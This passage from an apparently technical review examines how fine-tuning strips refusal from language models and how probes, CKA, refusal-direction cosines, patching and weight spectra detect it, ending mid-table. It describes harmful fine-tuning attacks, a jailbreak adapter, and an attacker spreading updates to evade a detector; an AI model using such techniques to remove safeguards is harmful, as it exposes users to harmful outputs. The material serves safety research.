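The decision probe may have failed because the outcome depended on how the model's reasoning unfolded after the prompt, which a probe at the end of the prompt can't predict. Fine-tuning need not have broken a decision at that point. The fine-tuned models still gave no harmful answer to 75% to 80% of the prompts, but they now often wrote out their reasoning first, in 46% of answers for the 3B model and 60% for the 7B model. About 40% of the answers with reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of those without. The 14B model also fits this explanation, since it almost never wrote out its reasoning.

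*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a refusal probe to every token of the reasoning in several models. In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed about as high as in the well-aligned ones for most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. A decision probe for a reasoning model therefore has to cover the reasoning as well as the prompt.

The 26 examples of compliance are also very few for training a classifier on vectors of 2,048 numbers. Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is so rare, because a probe may rank the fulfilled requests correctly and still classify them all as refusals. AUROC would have shown whether this happened, since it measures ranking without depending on a threshold.

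### Locating the affected layers with CKA

Because the decision probe failed at every layer, its failure does not single out any of them. To find the layers where fine-tuning had changed the handling of harmful requests, Zhu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts. Let X and Y hold the two checkpoints' hidden states at one layer, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

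CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, each of which lists the dot products between all pairs of prompts in one checkpoint. CKA is 1 if the prompts have the same arrangement in both checkpoints, even if one has rotated or uniformly stretched it.

The CKA distance is 1 − CKA. Zhu and colleagues divided the distance on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones:

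r = (1 − CKA_harmful) / (1 − CKA_harmless).

At layer 23 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones, so r was 0.181/0.080, or about 2.3. The last layer changed far more, with distances of 0.54 and 0.53, but by almost the same amount for both kinds of prompts. Zhu and colleagues selected layers 20 to 26 in the 3B model, where r was at least 1.45, and layers 15 to 19 in the 7B model, where r was between 1.25 and 1.50. In the aligned checkpoints, the decision probe beat its baseline within both ranges.

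Choosing the range takes some judgement. Layer 6 of the 3B model had a ratio of 2.21, almost as high as the peak, but the distances there were so small that the ratio is mostly noise. In the 7B model, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 had distances of 0.06 to 0.09 on harmful prompts and ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, which were higher than the ratio for layer 19, a selected layer. No obvious cut-off excludes these four layers.

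CKA subtracts the means, so it also can't detect a shift that is the same for all prompts in the set, and such shifts matter for safety loss. If fine-tuning moved every harmful prompt's state by the same vector, CKA on harmful prompts would stay at exactly 1, although a frozen probe's threshold could fail completely. Lee and colleagues found large shifts in average score in their checkpoints, so engineers who use CKA should also compare the mean states.

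Zhu and colleagues tested the selected layers by repeating the fine-tune with a penalty on changes in those layers along a direction that separates refusals from compliance, rather than by patching them. In the 7B model, this reduced harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the original rate, but extending the penalty beyond the selected range to layer 23 raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalizing the selected layers reduced harmful answers only from 20.3% to 18.7%, and the rate returned to 10.0% only after the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. CKA therefore found a sufficient set of layers at the first attempt in one of the two models. Penalizing an equal number of other layers would have shown how much the choice of layers mattered.

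A layer sweep would be a more direct test, but it needs much more compute when the answers include written reasoning. The fine-tuning examples averaged 2,408 tokens. If the answers were equally long, lockstep patching of the example model would take about 1.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, ten times as many as with 192-token answers.

### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled prompts and training. The logit lens needs neither, because it uses the model's own output step as the decoder. It takes the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ, at the position where the answer begins, and treats it as if it were the final one:

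z_ℓ = W_U · RMSNorm(h_ℓ).

RMSNorm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is its output matrix, and z_ℓ contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, decoding a prompt's last position at all 32 layers takes about as much arithmetic as processing two more tokens.

For every layer of the aligned and the damaged checkpoint, Guo and colleagues used these logits to compute the same refusal margin as in their patching experiment. In the aligned checkpoint, the refusal logit grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance logit, so the margin became positive near the output. The refusal logit also grew in the damaged checkpoint, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further, and the margin never became positive. They infer that fine-tuning left the refusal signal in place and that compliance now overrides it.

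The margin supports the second half of that claim better than the first. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them. A rising refusal logit could therefore reflect a general growth of logits in the late layers. The lens results cover only harmful prompts, and if the refusal logit grew just as much on a request for a cake recipe, its growth would not be evidence of a surviving refusal signal. The lens is also less reliable in the early and middle layers, because training fitted the output matrix only to states from the last layer.

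### Where patching added the causal claim

Guo and colleagues describe the logit lens as observational and base their causal claim on patching. But their last-layer patch adds little to the lens, which at that layer gives the model's actual output. Their patches at earlier layers have weaker effects, which agrees with the lens result that the competition between outputs is resolved in the late layers, though this evidence is limited because they patched only a single position.

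The patching experiments of Lee and colleagues add to their probe result. In Llama, patching in aligned states from harmful prompts restored refusal, but patching in those from harmless prompts hardly did. The damaged upper layers therefore still respond to something that distinguishes harmful requests, which no probe could have established. Patching also showed that a model may not refuse even when a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Frozen probes still ranked prompts well at layers 19 and 24 of the damaged Llama checkpoints, but those checkpoints refused nothing until an aligned state replaced their own at a similar depth.

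It remains unclear what the damaged states lack. One candidate is the shift that spoils the probe's threshold, since later layers may depend on a threshold of their own. Engineers can test this by patching only the part of the state that the probe measures. If s_A and s_D are the probe's scores for the aligned and the damaged state, the patched state is

h = h_D + ((s_A − s_D) / ‖w‖²) w,

which has exactly the aligned score and otherwise equals the damaged state. If refusal returns, and an equally long step in a random direction doesn't restore it, the shift was part of the cause. If refusal doesn't return, the damaged state may lack something else, or the later layers may use a different direction from w, which logistic regression chose only because it separates the prompts. With lockstep generation on 40 prompts, the test takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per layer, a fifth of the behavioural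 test.

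## Comparing refusal directions before and after fine-tuning

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, so unlike a probe, it doesn't require training a classifier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied this difference in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the hidden states nearly eliminated refusal of harmful prompts, and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones. If refusal depends on a single direction, comparing that direction before and after fine-tuning should measure the safety loss with little compute.

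### Direction, angle and projection

Let μ_harmful and μ_harmless be a checkpoint's mean hidden states on the two sets of prompts, at one layer and one token position. The *refusal direction* is

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

and r̂ = r/‖r‖ is the same vector scaled to length 1. To remove the direction from a hidden state h, a program computes

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂.

If r_A comes from the aligned checkpoint and r_D from the damaged one, the *direction cosine* is

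cos(r_A, r_D) = (r_A·r_D) / (‖r_A‖ ‖r_D‖).

The cosine similarity between two refusal directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A rotation of 20° gives 0.94 and one of 54° gives 0.59. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so even a value of 0.2 means the directions are related.

The same forward passes give two other numbers. The magnitude ‖r‖ is the distance between the two means. The *projected magnitude* r̂_A·h is how far a hidden state h lies along the aligned checkpoint's direction.

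The cosine between the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning is not enough on its own, as an invented example with two-dimensional hidden states shows. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first entry of the state is above 4.

| Checkpoint | Mean on harmful prompts | Mean on harmless prompts | Cosine | ‖r‖ | Projection of harmful mean | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
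| Aligned | (6, 1) | (1, 1) | – | 5 | 6 | refuses |
| Projection shrinks | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | complies |
| Both means shift | (3, 1) | (−2, 1) | 1 | 5 | 3 | complies |
| Later layers now require 8 | (6, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 6 | complies |
| Prompts differ in a new way | (6, 6) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 7.1 | 6 | refuses |

In three of the fine-tuned checkpoints, refusal disappears while the cosine stays at 1. If both mean activations shift by the same amount, the shift cancels in the subtraction, so the cosine and ‖r‖ stay the same but the projection changes. Such shifts are plausible, since they also explain much of the lost probe accuracy described earlier. If only the later layers change, all three numbers stay the same. In the last row, the direction rotates by 45° but the model refuses as before.

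The subtraction also gives a vector for any model, including one that never refuses. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) removed a refusal direction from the states of four chat models and trained new classifiers on what was left. The classifiers still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.949 in Qwen2.5 and above 0.99 in the other three. The direction computed from a damaged checkpoint may therefore reflect differences between the prompts that have nothing to do with refusal. Adding the direction and removing it can test whether it affects refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried to update the direction during a defensive fine-tune but found the result "very unstable" and unlikely to pass both tests, so it used a direction computed in advance.

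### Evidence that drift accompanies safety loss

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 for ten passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed the refusal direction during training. In all three models the direction drifted steadily away from the original, with the largest change within the first pass. The drift generally increased with depth in the Llama models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers, though it was also strong in the deep layers.

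To test whether drift contributes to safety loss, they repeated the training with a penalty. Let z₀ be the projection of a hidden state onto the original refusal direction before training, and z_t the projection at training step t. The new objective is

L = L_task + α Σ |z_t − z₀|,

where the sum covers every layer and every token of the desired answer. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty reduced both the drift and the safety loss without hurting task performance. Raising α to 1 or 2 made the model safer still, but it learned less of the task. Du and colleagues then applied a strong penalty only at the start of training and added 1,000 safety examples, which gave better results. Safety examples can help by themselves, so this improved version is weaker evidence about the direction.

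The simple version is better evidence than a correlation because Du and colleagues intervened on the hidden states. But a penalty on every layer also limits how much the model can change in general. An equally strong penalty along random directions would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal. The penalty also acts on projections rather than the cosine, so it may work by preventing the shrinkage or shift in the invented example.

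Training on harmful data produces larger rotations. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), such training rotated coding models' harmfulness direction by 54.4° on average and reduced the probability that they would open with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With a defence called SafeHold, the direction rotated by 20.4° and the probability stayed between 0.34 and 0.77.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, replace the single direction with a *refusal cone*. They take k perpendicular directions b₁ to b_k associated with refusal in the aligned model, and the cone consists of all their combinations with non-negative coefficients. If the matrix B₀ has these directions as columns, the projected magnitude of a state is ‖B₀ᵀh‖. They extract a second set, B_t, from the fine-tuned checkpoint and define the drift as

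Drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*.

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. For k = 1, the drift is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. As attack success rose, the projected magnitude fell and the drift grew. They report that these geometric changes closely track attack success, but this is weak support for using them to measure safety loss, because anything that changes steadily within one training run, including the number of steps, will track attack success. A diagnosis should also keep the sign of each projection, because the projected magnitude of a cone is a length and cannot distinguish a state at +6 along a direction from one at −6.

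Their training method penalises changes to hidden states inside the refusal subspace, and it kept attack success close to that of the aligned models. This result supports a causal role for these directions, but it does not establish that cosine similarity can rank finished checkpoints.

### Twenty public checkpoints

Han and Takahashi (2026) compared refusal directions before and after fine-tuning in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They used 20 public checkpoints with 1 to 27 billion weights, most of them fine-tunes by other people. For each one, they measured the direction cosine at a middle layer and the average fall in four scores: safety on harmful requests, safety on cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability.

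The cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 among those of Qwen3-1.7B. It was only weakly associated with damage. The rank correlation, which is negative when lower cosines go with more damage, was −0.45 for the eight small Llama checkpoints, −0.23 for these and the four small Qwen checkpoints together, and no more than about 0.3 in size for all 20. The table shows some of the cases, with negative numbers for improvements.

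| Checkpoint | Cosine | Fall in safety on harmful requests (points) | Fall in the four-score average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | 0.18 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | 0.41 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | −18.5 | 0.9 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen) | 0.92 | −0.5 | 10.1 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | 0.97 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | 0.98 | −6.2 | −3.0 |

Sushi-Coder is the clearest counterexample. Its refusal direction barely rotated and it kept 95% of the original separation between the prompt groups, yet its safety score fell by 13.5 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a fine-tune for calling software tools, is the opposite case. Its cosine was much lower, but its safety improved by a large margin.

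DynaGuard, which Han and Takahashi also cite as a model with a high cosine and substantial damage, is not an example of hidden safety loss. It lost points mainly through over-refusal and lower general ability, and its safety on harmful requests improved slightly. A jailbreak adapter for Qwen3.5-27B changed only layers 48 to 63. Han and Takahashi measured the direction at layer 28, which the adapter could not affect, so the cosine was 1.00.

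Averaging the four scores hides part of the cosine's association with safety. Using the published safety scores alone, the rank correlation is −0.83 for the eight small Llama checkpoints, and −0.79 without the one that is actually the original base model. Adding the four Qwen checkpoints weakens it to about −0.5, because the Qwen checkpoint with the lowest cosine gained the most safety. The cosine may therefore help rank fine-tunes of one model, but these samples are so small that a few checkpoints determine the result. The safety scores are also noisy, which would tend to weaken any correlation. The three judge models all agreed on only 22% of answers from repaired versions of the checkpoints.

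### Safer models with more drift

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested this comparison in a more controlled way. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. They mixed the same 500 safety prompts into each task, using either *exposure*, which trained the model on written refusals and helpful answers, or *distillation*, which trained it to reproduce the original model's logits.

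For Mistral, exposure left attack success an average of 51.1 points below the original model's rate, compared with 5.4 points for distillation. Exposure also rotated the refusal direction further, so the checkpoint with the higher cosine similarity to the original direction was the one that complied with more harmful requests. The paper concludes that preserving the original direction "is not a reliable proxy for behavioral safety".

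Exposure also raised over-refusal by 53.4 points, so the rotation accompanied a large change in refusal. But the angle of rotation cannot show whether a model refuses more or less than before.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each checkpoint's own direction and measured the relative fall in refusal,

1 − (refusal rate after removal) / (refusal rate before removal).

In Llama, removing the extracted direction after exposure left most refusals intact. Refusal in those checkpoints no longer depended mainly on that direction, so the angle between it and the original direction has little bearing on whether they refuse.

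Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, found a similar mismatch in WildGuard, a model that screens requests for other models. After training on 2,000 Alpaca examples, its refusal rate on 20 test prompts fell from 35% to 5%, or from seven refusals to one. But the separation between its harmful and harmless means (their distance divided by the spread within the groups) rose from 0.97 to 1.01. In Granite Guardian, another screening model, refusal and separation both fell to zero.

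Hossain and colleagues attribute WildGuard's loss to a change that occurs after the representation they measured. But they measured at the last layer, and their adapters did not change the output matrix that follows it. A shift common to both means, or a change along some other direction, seems a better explanation.

### Choices that change the cosine

The cosine depends on where engineers measure it. Han and Takahashi found that using a different layer, or averaging over several final tokens, could change it by about 0.5 for several checkpoints, even though the models' behaviour stayed the same. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) chose the layer with the largest gap in average projection between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. This rule is reasonable for the aligned checkpoint, but choosing a new layer for each damaged checkpoint would make their cosines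 hard to compare.

Token position matters because harmfulness and refusal show up at different tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represent harm internally. A cosine measured at the last token of the request could therefore stay high in a model that has stopped refusing.

As with probes, using everyday harmless prompts makes the result partly reflect differences in topic and vocabulary. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed some of these differences by using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The mix of harmful topics also needs to stay the same before and after fine-tuning, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, though refusal directions varied less.

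Sampling noise lowers the cosine even when the model has not changed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* resampled its 256 prompt pairs 64 times and obtained cosines of about 0.9 in most layers, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in Qwen's early layers. A simple approximation shows how this depends on sample size. If the error in each estimated direction is random and ε times as long as the true vector, two independent estimates have a cosine of about

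1 / (1 + ε²).

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an ε of one third. Four times as many prompts would halve ε and raise the cosine to 0.97. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints also helps, because the two direction estimates then share much of their error. Engineers can resample the prompts and recompute the cosine each time to see whether a value of, say, 0.88 can be distinguished from no change.

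One direction may also cover only part of the model's refusal behaviour. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* steered a model away from its refusal direction, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 68% to 20%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models to have several refusal directions. In each model, four to six directions could each push compliance with harmless prompts below 80% on their own. In such a model, fine-tuning could weaken one direction while another still produced refusals, and the difference in means would combine the two directions.

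### Predicting fragility before fine-tuning

A related score tries to predict which aligned models will lose their refusals most easily. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, a different group from the one behind the patching experiments, compare an aligned model with the base model from which its developers trained it. At each layer ℓ, they find the direction v_ℓ along which the aligned model's states vary most relative to the base model's. Their Geometric Fragility Score is

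GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) |d_ℓ| (1 − |cos(v_ℓ, r_ℓ)|),

where L is the number of layers and d_ℓ is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along v_ℓ, in standard deviations. A high score means that the prompts separate strongly in late layers, along directions that differ from the refusal direction.

They then trained seven models with LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Before this training, five of the models complied with at most 10% of harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score of these five, 1.315, and after 200 examples it complied with an average of 68% of harmful requests (48% to 80% across runs). The other four scored between 1.468 and 2.285, and all complied with 100%.

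The score identified the most resistant of five models at one dataset size, which a random guess would do one time in five. Gemma also reached 100% compliance at some of the smaller sizes. The other four models tied, so the experiment cannot show whether a score of 1.5 is better than one of 2.3. *Skin-Deep* describes the result as an association, not a calibrated forecast. The score might eventually help a team choose which model to fine-tune, but it does not diagnose a checkpoint that is already damaged.

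A model can have a large separation and still refuse few harmful requests. With chat formatting, Mistral-7B-v0.3 had one of the largest separations, at 6.2 standard deviations, but it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests before Lee and colleagues damaged it. They had to exclude it from their patching experiments for this reason.

### When to follow the cosine with a patch

The cosine is most useful for comparing successive checkpoints of one training run, or several fine-tunes of one model, with the layer, token position and prompts held fixed. A sudden drop at one checkpoint is a good reason to run the behavioural test on it early, but the test is still needed when the cosine is high.

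Patching is most informative when the fine-tuned model clearly refuses less often, but the cosine between the two refusal directions is still near 1 and the projections of both means have hardly moved. Either the fine-tuned model's states lack something that these averages don't capture, or its later layers no longer turn those states into refusals. Lockstep patching at the measured layer can separate these explanations, because inserting the aligned model's state restores refusal only if the later layers can still turn that state into a refusal.

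If the projection has shrunk or shifted, engineers can first run the single-component patch described for probes, using r̂_A instead of w, and patch the full state only if that doesn't restore refusal. If a model has a low cosine but refuses as well as before, as Qwen3-1.7B-FC does, patching is unnecessary because there is no lost refusal to restore.

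## Inspecting the weight change itself

Probes, refusal directions and patches all depend on the prompts that engineers choose. The weight difference doesn't, because it is a property of the two checkpoints alone. If a matrix is W_A in the aligned checkpoint and W_D in the damaged one, the difference is

ΔW = W_D − W_A.

A program can compute the weight change for every matrix in the model, then measure its size, how many directions it spans and how much it overlaps with the changes made by earlier safety training.

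### How much changed, and in which layers

The usual measure of size is ‖ΔW‖, the same Frobenius norm as in the CKA formula. Dividing it by ‖W_A‖ gives the relative drift of the matrix. Squared norms add up across layers, so they show how the change is distributed over depth. If four layers have squared norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first three account for 60% of the total.

A weight difference of exactly zero is the most useful result. If every matrix below some layer has zero difference, both checkpoints compute identical states up to that layer, so a layer sweep can skip the layers below it, where patching changes nothing. Scanning the weight differences would also immediately reveal the jailbreak adapter for Qwen3.5-27B, which the direction cosine did not detect.

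Norms can also show that a checkpoint was trained from a different model than assumed. Han and Takahashi measured the relative drift of one middle-layer MLP matrix in each of their 20 public checkpoints. Of the eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, three had the same drift, 18.3%, while the other five had between 0.9% and 3.8%. One of the three is Meta's base model, which never had chat training. The other two, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, were therefore probably trained from the base model, and nearly all their apparent drift is the distance between Meta's base and chat models. If so, they never had the chat model's safety training, and a patching experiment could not show how fine-tuning damaged it.

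The norm is a poor measure of damage. Sushi-Coder drifted by only 1.9% but became much less safe, while Vikhr-Instruct drifted by 2.4% and became safer. Across the 12 small Llama and Qwen checkpoints, the rank correlation between drift and the fall in safety, calculated from the published figures, is 0.59, but it is only 0.23 without the three checkpoints that drifted by 18.3%. A norm over all the matrices might work better than a norm over one.

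Controlled experiments on a single model also give little support for relying on the size of the weight change. After an ordinary attack with 100 harmful examples on Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues measured an average norm of about 0.61 per adapted matrix. Two modified attacks ended at about 0.23 and 0.22, and refusal was at most 0.06 in all the successful runs. When they locked more and more of the lower layers, the total norm fell to 0.55 of its unrestricted value, but the attack still removed refusal. Very small updates may be harmless, since deleting the update's four largest components every 25 training steps in one run kept the average norm at 0.022 and refusal at its original 0.96.

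### Singular values and the participation ratio

Two updates of equal size can have very different structure. The singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ and writes along one output direction uᵢ, with a strength given by the singular value σᵢ. The squared singular values add up to ‖ΔW‖², so each one's share of the total measures how much of the change it accounts for. The *participation ratio* condenses all these shares into an effective number of directions:

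PR = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴.

Suppose a change has four singular values, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so PR = 12² / (81 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.71. The change has rank 4, but it behaves more like a change in one or two directions, because the first direction accounts for 75% of the squared norm. If the four singular values were equal, PR would be 4. For a LoRA update, PR can't exceed the adapter's rank r.

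In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ordinary harmful fine-tunes at rank 16 used about four to six effective directions. Harmless fine-tunes looked almost the same. Three adapters trained on 100 harmless examples had ratios between 3.63 and 3.97, and three trained on 100 harmful examples had ratios between 3.43 and 3.53. Mixtures with 5% to 35% harmful data had ratios between 3.54 and 3.93, mostly within the harmless range, even though 5% was enough to reduce refusal to 0.10 or less.

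They also used this statistic to build a detector that warns when one weight repair, deleting the update's two largest singular directions, will fail. The score is the participation ratio divided by the adapter's rank, averaged over the attention matrices. To calibrate it, they trained 75 harmless adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, varying the Alpaca subset, rank and training schedule. They set the threshold at 0.546, which flagged three of the 75.

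They then tried the repair on 26 successful attacks and counted it as a failure if it restored less than 80% of the original refusal. It failed on 14, and the detector flagged three of them, all from an attacker who had deliberately spread the update over many directions. The detector missed the other 11, which were ten ordinary harmful fine-tunes and one attack that had repeatedly removed the largest directions during training. Their scores, 0.302 to 0.371, were typical of harmless adapters.

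The next table helps to explain the misses. It follows the same kind of attack through longer and longer training, averaged over three seeds.

| Passes over the data | Average norm per matrix | Participation ratio | Share of the two largest directions | Refusal after deleting those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 6.19 | 50% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 55% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 4.70 | 59% | 0.71 |
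| 5 | 0.61 | 4.61 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 4.58 | 61% | 0.34 |

Between three and eight passes, the effectiveness of the repair halved while the spectrum hardly changed. The norm kept growing, so it would have been the better warning sign in this series. But the attacker's spread-out update had a norm of only 0.23, close to the norm after a single pass, and deleting its two largest directions restored no refusal.

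A high participation ratio is still a good reason to suspect an adapter, though an ordinary ratio is not evidence of safety. The spread-out attack scored about 0.97, while the highest score among the harmless adapters was 0.554. When Lee and colleagues weakened the update-spreading penalty by a factor of about 300, the attack's score never fell below 0.80.

### Where the update is and where refusal returns

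The largest weight changes are not necessarily the ones that stopped refusal, so engineers can't reliably skip the layer sweep and read the recovery depth from the norms. For each update on four checkpoints, Lee and colleagues found the depth below which 75% of the squared norm lies. When they raised the number of harmful examples from 50 to 100, this depth increased on average in all four checkpoints, but the average recovery depth did not change. Someone choosing layers by norm would therefore have moved to later layers, although patching showed no such shift.

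The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the sweep skipped several layers between measurements and could have missed a small shift in recovery depth.

The difference could also be real. By 50 examples the models had already stopped refusing, and further training may mainly have taught the upper layers to word harmful answers. That would increase the norm of the weight change without affecting the point at which an aligned state can restore refusal. The earlier patches fit this explanation because they restored refusal while leaving the changed upper layers in place.

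### Overlap with the alignment update

Norms and spectra contain no safety-specific information. One way to add it is to compare the fine-tune with the *alignment update*, which is the aligned model's weights minus those of the base model it was trained from. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the main output directions of this update as a "safety subspace" and measures how prominent they remain after fine-tuning.

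Let A be the alignment update of one matrix and F the change from later fine-tuning. Let the columns of U_k be the k output directions with the largest singular values in A. The shares of the norm that lie in the subspace before and after fine-tuning are

R_align = ‖U_k U_kᵀ A‖ / ‖A‖,

R_ft = ‖U_k U_kᵀ (A + F)‖ / ‖A + F‖.

The measure is the ratio R_ft / R_align. A value of 1 means that the safety subspace is as prominent as before, and a lower value means that it is less prominent.

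To test it, they aligned Llama-2-7B with four different amounts of preference data, then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 0% or 1% of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the results for k = 10, averaged over all weight matrices.

| Alignment examples | R_align | R_ft | Ratio | Attack success after fine-tuning |
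|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

Models that kept more of the safety subspace generally stayed safer. Perin and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting the directions in that subspace.

The ratio can fall without any such counteraction, though, because F also appears in the denominator. Suppose F lies entirely outside the safety subspace and is perpendicular to A. The numerator of R_ft then stays the same while the denominator grows, and the ratio becomes

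1 / √(1 + (‖F‖ / ‖A‖)²).

A fine-tune 2.3 times as large as the alignment update would produce the table's lowest ratio, 0.39, even if it changed nothing along the safety directions. Such a size is plausible because the learning rate for the mathematics training was ten times that for alignment. More alignment data also means more training steps and probably a larger A, which alone raises the ratio. The trend in the table may therefore reflect only the relative sizes of the two updates. Comparing the two numerators, ‖U_k U_kᵀ (A + F)‖ and ‖U_k U_kᵀ A‖, would show whether the part inside the subspace had shrunk.

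With only four models, one uncertain value also matters a great deal. For the model with 22,500 examples, *LoX* reports attack success after mathematics training as 33%, 47% and 53% in different places. If 33% is correct, three of the four models would be nearly tied.

### Drift along safety and danger directions

A team can also produce a reference by further training, rather than taking it from the original alignment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained an aligned model on safety preferences and called the resulting weight change the safety direction. They obtained a danger direction by training the same model on harmful answers. Adding the safety direction to the model's weights made it safer, and adding the danger direction made it less safe.

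They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and followed its weights θ_t from the starting point θ₀. At each step they computed the projection

p(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖,

where V is one of the two directions. In three models and on two everyday instruction datasets, the projection onto the danger direction rose throughout training. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero or went slightly negative.

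Safety did not decline in proportion to the drift. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, the danger projection rose from 0 to 6 while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the score fell below 1. Llama-3.1-8B's safety declined more evenly during training on Alpaca. A given projection therefore corresponds to different amounts of safety loss at different points in training and in different models.

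The training method could also explain some of the rise in projection onto the danger direction. Wang and colleagues obtained that direction by supervised fine-tuning, which the harmless runs also used, but they obtained the safety direction with a preference method. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore move this model along the danger direction whatever the data. A third direction from unrelated harmless data would have served as a control.

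Their second experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They scored each harmless example by how far one training step on it would push the weights toward danger rather than safety, with all steps scaled to equal length. They then ranked the examples by score and trained separate models on five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, attack success was 71% after training on the highest group and 3% after training on the lowest. Attack success fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Because all the groups contained harmless examples and the models were trained in the same way, scores based on these directions evidently partly reflect how much harm an example does.

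The scores depended on the weights used to compute them. Wang and colleagues chose weights at which safety was highly sensitive to movement along the two directions. With scores computed at less sensitive weights, attack success after training on the highest-scoring group fell from 71% to 38%. The method is therefore better suited to choosing data before fine-tuning than to diagnosing a finished checkpoint.

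### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Inspecting the weights would be much more useful if safety occupied its own subspace, separate from everything else the model has learned. Engineers could then measure the damage there and ignore the rest of the update. Perin and colleagues argue that such a subspace exists, but Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) dispute that safety can be separated from other behaviour this way.

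The best evidence for the subspace comes from rebuilding models rather than measuring them. Perin and colleagues added only the few largest components of the alignment update to the base weights. Three per matrix were enough to bring attack success to 0% in most of their models, and six in the remaining one. They also strengthened these components before fine-tuning, by setting

W = W_base + A + α U_k U_kᵀ A.

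With k = 6 and α = 1.25, attack success fell from 52% to 7% after later training on Dolly, and it fell from 63% to 9% after training on 100 harmful examples. The gains were less consistent in other models. On Mistral-7B, attack success after Alpaca training fell only from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. In the Llama model aligned with the least data, the change raised one attack's success rate from 69% to 81%.

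A few directions are enough to install refusal, but they may also affect ordinary answers. Strengthening them before any fine-tuning lowered the model's helpfulness on ordinary requests from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale. However, the experiments didn't test whether an equally large change in random directions would have lowered it as much.

Lee and colleagues tested more directly how fine-tuning does its damage. They used the weight difference between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model to filter harmful updates, keeping mainly the part of each update along the largest alignment directions. This left between 8% and 17% of the update's norm. As a control, they shrank the whole update to the same norm without changing its direction.

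| Harmful fine-tune | Refusal after filtering | Refusal after equal shrinking |
|---|---|---|
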